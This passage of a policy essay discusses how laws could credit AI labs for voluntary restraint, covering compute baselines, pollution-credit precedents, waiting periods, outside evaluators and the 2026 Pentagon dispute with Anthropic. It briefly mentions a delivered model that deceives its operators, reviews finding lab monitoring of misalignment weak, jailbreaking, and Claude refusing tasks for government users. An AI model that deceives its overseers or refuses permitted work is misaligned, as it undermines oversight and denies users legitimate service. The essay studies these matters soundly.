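Congress could avoid such a drastic cut by setting the total separately and using past compute only to divide it. The choice of base year would still matter. The faster-growing lab would get 50% of the total with this year as the base, 43% with last year and 36% with the year before. An older base year protects a lab that recently held back, but it also penalizes one that was merely small at the time.

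### Early credit in pollution control

Companies that cut greenhouse gases in the 1990s feared the same treatment as Lab A. Section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the US Energy Department to create a voluntary registry where companies could record their reductions. More than 200 companies and other organizations were reporting by 2000, many hoping for credit under a later law.

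The registry was too permissive to support that. A company could report a single successful project and leave out the rest of its business. It could also measure a reduction against what it thought its emissions would otherwise have been, so a company whose emissions rose from 100 tons to 110 could claim a reduction of 10 by saying it had expected 120. Companies certified their own figures.

Bills from Senators John Chafee, Connie Mack and Joseph Lieberman in 1998 and 1999 would have let the president sign agreements promising companies credits for early emissions cuts, usable if the United States later adopted binding limits. Neither bill passed. Some opponents feared that companies holding the credits would lobby for those limits. Others pointed out that the credits would come out of a fixed national allowance, so businesses too small or too new to have acted early would face deeper cuts,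 which is also Lab B's complaint in the compute example.

In 2002 President George W. Bush asked the Energy Department to ensure that a later climate policy did not penalize companies for registering emissions reductions. Revised guidelines in 2006 required large companies to report on their whole business before they could register a reduction. The federal government suspended the registry in 2011 and never adopted an emissions cap under which companies could have used their records.

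California's vaguer promise worked better. Its 2006 climate law, AB 32, required regulators to ensure "appropriate credit for early voluntary reductions" but did not define "appropriate." When the state's carbon market began in 2013, regulators gave many factories free permits based on their output multiplied by a benchmark for emissions per unit of product. Suppose the benchmark is 0.7 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of cement. A plant that had already cut its emissions to 0.7 gets all the permits it needs for free, while one still at 0.9 has to buy permits for the difference. Nobody has to establish when or why the cleaner plant improved.

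The EPA used a capped reserve in its market for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Its 1998 rule for eastern states set aside 200,000 tons of extra allowances. States could award them to plants that cut emissions before the market opened, or to plants that needed more time. To claim early credit under the agency's model rule, a plant had to measure its emissions with the monitoring the market would later require. The extra allowances expired after the first two seasons.

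The reserve loosened the limit substantially, since the regional limit later stood at a little over 500,000 tons a summer, but everyone knew the maximum in advance. An AI law could instead take the reserve from within the limit. If Congress held back 10% of the 128 units for early restraint and divided the rest by last year's use, Lab A would get 43.2 units plus the reserve of 12.8, or 56, and Lab B would get 72. This split is halfway between full grandfathering and equal shares.

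### When early credit is worth its cost

Peter Kennedy's "Optimal Early Action on Greenhouse Gas Emissions" (2002) examines how much a country should do to reduce emissions before a binding limit begins. Companies that expect a limit already have some reason to prepare, because investing gradually usually costs less than rushing at the end. Credit is most useful when companies would otherwise do too little, for example because others could learn from their experiments without paying, or because early cuts immediately benefit other people.

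In "Early Emissions Reduction Programs" (2002), Ian Parry and Michael Toman compared early credits for carbon dioxide cuts with an early trading program, and considered the trading program more promising. A voluntary credit scheme attracts companies whose emissions were going to fall anyway, which is the same problem that made the 33/50 results hard to interpret. A trading program that limits everyone's emissions early and lets companies save unused permits for later rewards extra cuts, and nobody has to work out what each company would otherwise have done.

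A simple calculation shows how much credit a government can afford. Let a be the share of claimed restraint that would not have happened without the credit. Let w be the harm that a day of restraint prevents now, relative to the harm that a day of relaxation causes later. If the government gives k days of later relief for each day of claimed restraint, the public comes out ahead only if

k < a × w

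For carbon dioxide, w is close to 1, because a ton emitted in ten years does about as much damage as a ton emitted now. For AI, w could be far lower, since labs would earn credit by restraining today's models and use it later on more dangerous ones. If half of the claimed restraint is genuine and a day's delay matters five times as much later, each day of delay should earn at most a tenth of a day of credit. Anthropic's six-week delay would then earn about four days. The figures are invented, but they are a strong argument for credits that expire quickly or apply only to the model the lab held back.

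### What to count

Outsiders have been measuring training compute badly, even though it looks like the natural unit because it is a single number and chips are hard to hide. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that people generally overestimate how much compute it uses for training. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had made the same error before. Willison (2025) reposted a correction that a writer made in March of that year, after Anthropic told the writer that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10²⁶ model either.

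A baseline that relied on public estimates could therefore reward a lab for a cut it never made. If analysts believe that Lab A used 100 units last year when it used 60, the lab can publish its true figure this year and appear to have cut 40%. The statement also covers only "most" of the year's models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the strongest ones may have used more.

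Even accurate compute figures can mislead, because labs keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose Lab A discovers a method that needs 60 units instead of 100. Its compute use falls exactly as in the opening example, but its model is no safer. McCandlish said that much of the recent gains came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone can miss strong models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most developers', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

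The purpose of the compute matters as well as the amount. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, including the chips, user, model and data involved, and that auditors check a public summary. In their illustration, a company spends 66% of its compute on research to improve capabilities when there is no slowdown. During a slowdown, it spends 20% on that research and 51% on serving customers. They consider the basic method too easy to cheat and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, auditors could confirm a cut from 66% to 20% but not one from 66% to 62%.

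Giving credit for restraint also requires deciding which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather include some harmless work than miss actual capabilities research. That is sensible for a limit, where the danger is undercounting. But when used for credit, the same broad definition would inflate the baseline, and a lab could drop the harmless work and seem to have cut more capabilities research than it had.

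Anthropic published estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research compute from July 13 to 20 and AI-led research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week's figures are useful, but they make a poor baseline because a lab could schedule its largest experiments for that week.

Capability is closer to what the public cares about. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed in November that labs adopt common limits on measures such as pretraining loss, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is 2 if the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of one-half, and 4 if it gives one-quarter.

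Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own record, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns later from reinforcement learning, so a lab could stop at the agreed loss and still make its model more capable.

Like California's benchmark, a common capability limit applies at the same level to everyone, so it doesn't penalize Lab A for having stopped short of it earlier, as a percentage cut would. But it doesn't reward Lab A either, and Lab B could reach the limit first.

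Release dates are the easiest thing to observe. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum gap between each lab's frontier releases. The gap would start at a couple of weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to a maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Anyone could check compliance, although the labs would still need a capability or compute test to decide which releases count. A bigger weakness is that release dates don't show how a lab uses a model before the public sees it.

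### When the clock starts

Waiting time avoids some of these problems because a day is the same length at every company. But a legal waiting period may not count time a lab has already waited, depending on when the period starts.

Suppose both labs finish training on March 1. Lab A voluntarily keeps its model out of its own research, while Lab B starts using its model for research immediately. On March 31 a law takes effect that bars each lab for 60 days from using a new model to improve later ones.

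| Clock starts | Lab A may use its model | Lab B may use its model | Days of waiting, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When training ends | April 30 | April 30 | 60 and 30 |
| When the law takes effect | May 30 | May 30 | 90 and 60 |
| On the first day of confirmed non-use | April 30 | May 30 | 60 and 60 |

Starting the clock when the law takes effect gives Lab A no credit for its first 30 days. Starting it when training ends credits those days, but also credits Lab B for a month in which it did not wait. By May 30, each lab has used its model for 30 days and held it back for 60, but only the last rule treats them equally. It is also the only rule that requires evidence of what a lab did internally.

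Lotz reports that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait begins after it trains a model that "advances the frontier". If a law requiring a 60-day wait took effect on the last day and counted confirmed non-use, Anthropic would have 46 days left to wait. Its six-week delay of pretraining would not count under any of the three clocks, because it came before the model existed.

That result is less unfair than it looks. A lab that delays training for six weeks can use the time to secure its computers, but it can't find out whether the finished model deceives its developer. It needs time after training to study the model. A law could still credit the earlier delay, for instance by counting security work the lab completed then toward a security requirement.

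### Telling restraint from ordinary delay

Programs that pay for reductions usually require additionality, meaning that the rewarded action would not have happened without the reward. If this test is applied literally, restraint shown before anyone offered credit always fails it. For example, a reward that did not exist can't have caused Anthropic's November delay. Crediting the delay afterward might still be fair, and might lead other labs to expect the same treatment.

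A legislature would get more restraint for the credit it gives by announcing now that it will count confirmed restraint from a stated date. This reverses the usual control date, because conduct after the date earns credit instead of losing it. Past restraint would then need only protection from penalty, so that Lab A gets no less than if it had never cut back.

Even with an advance promise, a regulator has to exclude delays with commercial causes, which can be hard, as OpenAI's position in September 2026 shows. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause with rival labs at a staff meeting. Around the same time, heavy use of the Astra model had left the company so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Such a company could slow its training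 and use the chips to serve paying customers. Both motives may be real, and no record of chip use could show which one caused the slowdown.

OpenAI's August pause, which Heath (2026) describes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, followed an accident. Crediting such a pause would reward a lab for having the accident, though a law could credit the weeks a lab added after fixing the immediate fault.

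Regulators can learn more from what a lab gives up during a delay than from its explanation. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. If the model had merely been late, the company would more likely have kept those people working on it, so the transfer is decent evidence that the delay was deliberate. However, the account is Amodei's own, and the company can move the staff back at any time.

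A better record would be made before the delay. A lab could file a sealed statement that it was ready to start a training run, listing the chips it had reserved and the data it had prepared, and an evaluator could check the statement before the lab announced that it was waiting. This would have been easy to do in November 2026, whereas evidence that the lab was ready is nearly impossible to reconstruct later.

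A lab may also withhold a model from customers while using it heavily itself. Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model that leads a quarter of a lab's research can help the lab get ahead of competitors even if nobody outside uses it.

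Withholding a model from the public prevents misuse by customers, and the lab gives up sales by doing so. But if Lab A withholds a model for six weeks and uses it during that time to build the next one, it has restrained its releases but not its internal research. A credit should specify which kind of restraint it rewards. The waiting period in Amodei's proposal would cover internal research, while a minimum gap between releases would not.

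### What outsiders can confirm

Most of these facts are internal to the company, so credit depends on someone with the access to check them. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic began giving such access in October 2026 to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says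 that evaluators should be expert and should hold no equity in the company they assess. It also lists compute and training details as too commercially sensitive to publish, but a regulator would need those details to calculate credit.

METR's best-known review that month shows how much outsiders can learn without such access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report of August 2026. Older terms let Anthropic veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and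 were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The private version also included examples missing from the public report, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who saw only the public report would have given the company too much credit. The review is a favorable sign for outside assessment, since METR published an unwelcome judgment while Anthropic still had the power to block it. However, METR checked only the company's argument and did not inspect its computers.

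METR had much more access for its next assessment, published on November 5, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. Much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by people who saw all of it.

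In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a law had given credit for staying below that threshold, a well-informed evaluator could not have been certain whether Anthropic had earned it.

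Evaluators should find it easier to confirm what a lab did than how dangerous its models are. For example, they could check access logs to see whether anyone used a certain model for research between two dates. They could then publish a yes or no and keep the logs private, so redaction would matter less.

| Claim | What an evaluator would check | How a lab might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Held a finished model for six weeks | Test results and release plans from before the delay | Calling an unfinished model finished |
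| Kept a model out of research for 14 days | Access logs | Using a near-copy under another name |
| Cut compute for capabilities research by 40% | Records of computing work | Relabeling research as safety or product work |
| Stayed below a capability limit | Its own tests of the model | Training the model further after the tests |

The evaluator also has to be willing to refuse the credit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with lab staff. Gyges compares this unfavorably with the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

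The criticism predates METR's unflattering autumn reviews, and few people outside the labs have the skills for this work. But those reviews gave Anthropic no legal benefit. Once an evaluator's approval can save a lab weeks of research time, the lab will be as tempted to pick a lenient evaluator as it is to pick a lenient certifier. A law could let a public agency choose the evaluators and guarantee their access. Until such a law exists, a government would be wise to limit credit to a few days off the waiting period for the same model, which would do the public little harm if the evaluator was wrong.

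## When the government is the customer

A government can penalize restraint without writing any safety rule, because it buys AI systems and controls their export. Suppose Lab A sells its model to the army on the condition that the model not choose targets without a human. The army can buy from Lab B instead, as any customer could. But the government can also tell defense contractors to stop using Lab A's model, or require a license before the lab serves anyone abroad. Lab A would then lose customers, which resembles lost market position (M), but a waiting period for every lab would not prevent this loss.

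The US government used all three powers against Anthropic between February and June 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself.

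That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

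Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a danger to national security. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

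The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. The formal designations followed in early March, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

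Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the contract was worth. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The California court blocked the measures on March 26, which limited the damage. Anthropic has grown substantially since then, but a smaller lab might not have survived until the ruling.

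### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued there and in California on the same day.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it. Michael's four-page memo had justified the designation partly by citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." He had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

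The government replied that Anthropic's statements were part of a contract negotiation, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused silently. It also argued that Anthropic could hide changes in a future model. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years while praising Claude, and it raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

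A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's judgment that relying on Claude was risky. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas.

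The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that this covers only people with hostile intentions. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the ruling for treating an openly stated license term like sabotage.

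Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable. During oral argument in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

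| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When Anthropic should have been heard | Before the designation | Afterward was soon enough |
| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The government made this point in September, when it told the appeals court that the designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which the wording can't explain.

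Lin's account of the evidence weakens one of the majority's points. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The military limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Katsas had a stronger argument about the future. At the hearing he said that the AI the military will need in three months will be "totally different" from today's, and no one can tell from Anthropic's current models how it will train the next one.

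Neither court gave companies a constitutional right to sell to the government on their own terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, and the First Amendment protected Anthropic's statements about its limits but not the limits themselves. A lab that refused quietly would have to rely on its right to a fair process and the wording of procurement law.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed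 rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the September ruling stands in the meantime.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown calls applying export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew the models from all its customers.

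The department said it was concerned that the models were vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards (Asokan 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Access returned the next day.

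The controls seem to have come from a worry about powerful models in general rather than from Anthropic's own warnings. Officials described their concern as jailbreaking and the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, and Amazon researchers had identified the weakness that Anthropic then fixed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic had held Mythos back for months and briefed senior officials on the model before sharing it outside the company. Its warnings may have made officials watch Mythos more closely, but that is a guess.

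It is also unclear why OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order. The earlier dispute may have mattered, or officials may have thought the jailbreaks more urgent. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile truce."

### Withholding a danger and refusing a use

In June the government demanded more restraint than Anthropic had chosen, and in February it punished the company for restraint. The kinds of caution were different. A lab that withholds a dangerous capability from the public is usually doing what officials want, and can still offer the capability to them, whereas refusing a use the government wants limits what officials themselves can do.

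Mythos shows that the government treats a lab's decision to keep a model off the market differently from its limits on government use. In April, while Anthropic was fighting the designations in court, White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on the model. News reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government may reward Lab A with a contract for keeping its network-breaking model off the market, but the lab may lose that contract and others if it then forbids the army to attack foreign networks with the model.

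A safety problem found after delivery can involve both kinds of restraint. A presidential memo issued in June requires a vendor to get the government's approval before it switches off, weakens or changes a model that the military relies on (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Soldiers should not lose a tool in the middle of a mission because a supplier has changed its mind. But if Lab A discovers that a model it has delivered deceives its operators, its safety framework might commit it to withdraw the model, and the memo would forbid it to do so without approval. The government could reduce this conflict by promising to decide on urgent safety repairs within hours.

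### Who should decide on military use

The government's best argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not the chief executive of an AI company. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military control belongs to the commander-in-chief and not to a technology company, according to MeriTalk. The government also has a practical argument. If a dozen suppliers each attached their own conditions, a commander might need a lawyer to find out which software they could use in an operation. Michael said that Anthropic once proposed that officials call it in real time for permission to go beyond a limit.

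Anthropic answers that declining to sell something is not a veto. Its lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer what a product can't do safely. "All lawful uses" offers limited protection where the law has not caught up with the technology.

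This reply works while the government has alternatives, as Hegseth said it did. If every capable lab refused the same use, together they could stop a democratic government from doing something its voters and courts allowed. The government would then have a stronger claim to compel a sale, though it would be better for Congress to make that decision than the Pentagon.

The democratic argument supports replacing Anthropic, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' military software, since soldiers rely on that too. It doesn't support Hegseth's attempt to stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning when it refused in April to suspend the designation also supports a narrow exclusion better than a broad one. The court said a suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during an armed conflict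 (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

### Rewards through purchasing

Governments can also use their purchases to reward caution. A proposal called "catalytic regulation" would combine a purchasing preference for AI systems whose safety has been verified with tax credits and access to computing power. An agency might discount bids for verified systems by 10% when comparing offers, so that Lab A's $108 million bid for a verified system beats Lab B's $100 million bid for an unverified one. Taxpayers would pay $8 million more for a safer system.

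Suppose a $200 million contract yields a 30% profit, and the preference raises Lab A's chance of winning it from 40% to 70%. The preference is then worth $18 million to the lab, so preferences on about four such contracts would cover the $70 million that its six-week delay cost.

Contracts of this size hardly matter to the largest labs. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement came to at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.1% of the $21.8 billion that analysts expected the company to earn in the last quarter of 2026. A public grant of $100 million worth of computing power would likewise add only about 1% to what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter, though it could transform a small developer or a university laboratory. A tax credit for safety research would help only labs that owe tax, unless the government paid it out in cash, and it would give labs a reason to relabel ordinary research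 as safety work.

Purchasing rules have much more influence when they also cover contractors. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars because so many of its customers also worked for the government. A rule that defense contractors use only verified models for sensitive work would affect even the biggest labs. Federal agencies already rely on a similar system for data security, a common authorization program for cloud services, and Claude received some of its highest approvals in June 2025. Private customers can treat such an approval as a sign of quality, and that signal may be worth more to a lab than the government's own business.

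A purchasing preference for cautious labs depends on what the buyer wants, and the Pentagon currently wants fewer restrictions. In the January memo where he demanded "any lawful use", Hegseth titled the section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." A lab that spent two years earning the preference could lose it when a new secretary took office. Congress could make the preference more dependable by writing it into law and having a civilian body set the safety criteria. Those criteria should cover only how safe a system is, leaving disputes about permitted uses to the contract.

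### Protection against retaliation

US procurement law already contains most of the usual protections. Before using either designation, the Pentagon had to find in writing that the designation was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The 2018 law that the D.C. Circuit applied also requires notice and a chance to respond, except in urgent cases. The White House Accord, which Anthropic signed four days after losing in that court, adds no protection.

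Written reasons proved useful in the California case. Michael's memo gave Lin direct evidence that the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's public statements. It also showed that Michael was wrong about the company's control over deployed models, a mistake Lin found Anthropic could easily have corrected if the Pentagon had consulted it first. The record did not describe the less intrusive measures officials had considered. But a more careful official could have left out any mention of the press, so the duty to give reasons may work only once against this kind of retaliation.

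Judge Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the D.C. Circuit let the designation it was reviewing take effect and ruled more than six months after the lawsuit began. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. That work may not come back even if the full court now rules for the company. Under the April order's reasoning, Anthropic also had no way to recover its financial losses if it won. Congress could allow compensation for an unlawful designation. This would give officials a reason to check their facts, but it might also make them hesitate over a real threat.

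Clearer criteria for designating a supply-chain risk would help most. Congress could adopt Henderson's reading and specify that an openly stated contract term is not a supply-chain risk by itself. The Pentagon could still decline to buy the product, require contractors to replace it in military systems, and use the designation against a supplier that hid a restriction or tampered with a model. In a real emergency, it could act immediately and hear the supplier's response within days.

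The export controls need their own criteria. The June letter applied to one company, and other labs could not tell from it how resistant to jailbreaking their models had to be. With a published test, Anthropic would have known what to fix before release, and its rivals would have been held to the same standard. The Commerce Department could publish the level of resistance it requires while keeping the details of individual attacks secret.

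Such protections matter less where the state has no comparable power. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European lab that refused a military use would rely on its contract, as Constantin points out. The lab would have no designation to challenge, but it also couldn't appeal to a regulator if the government chose another supplier.
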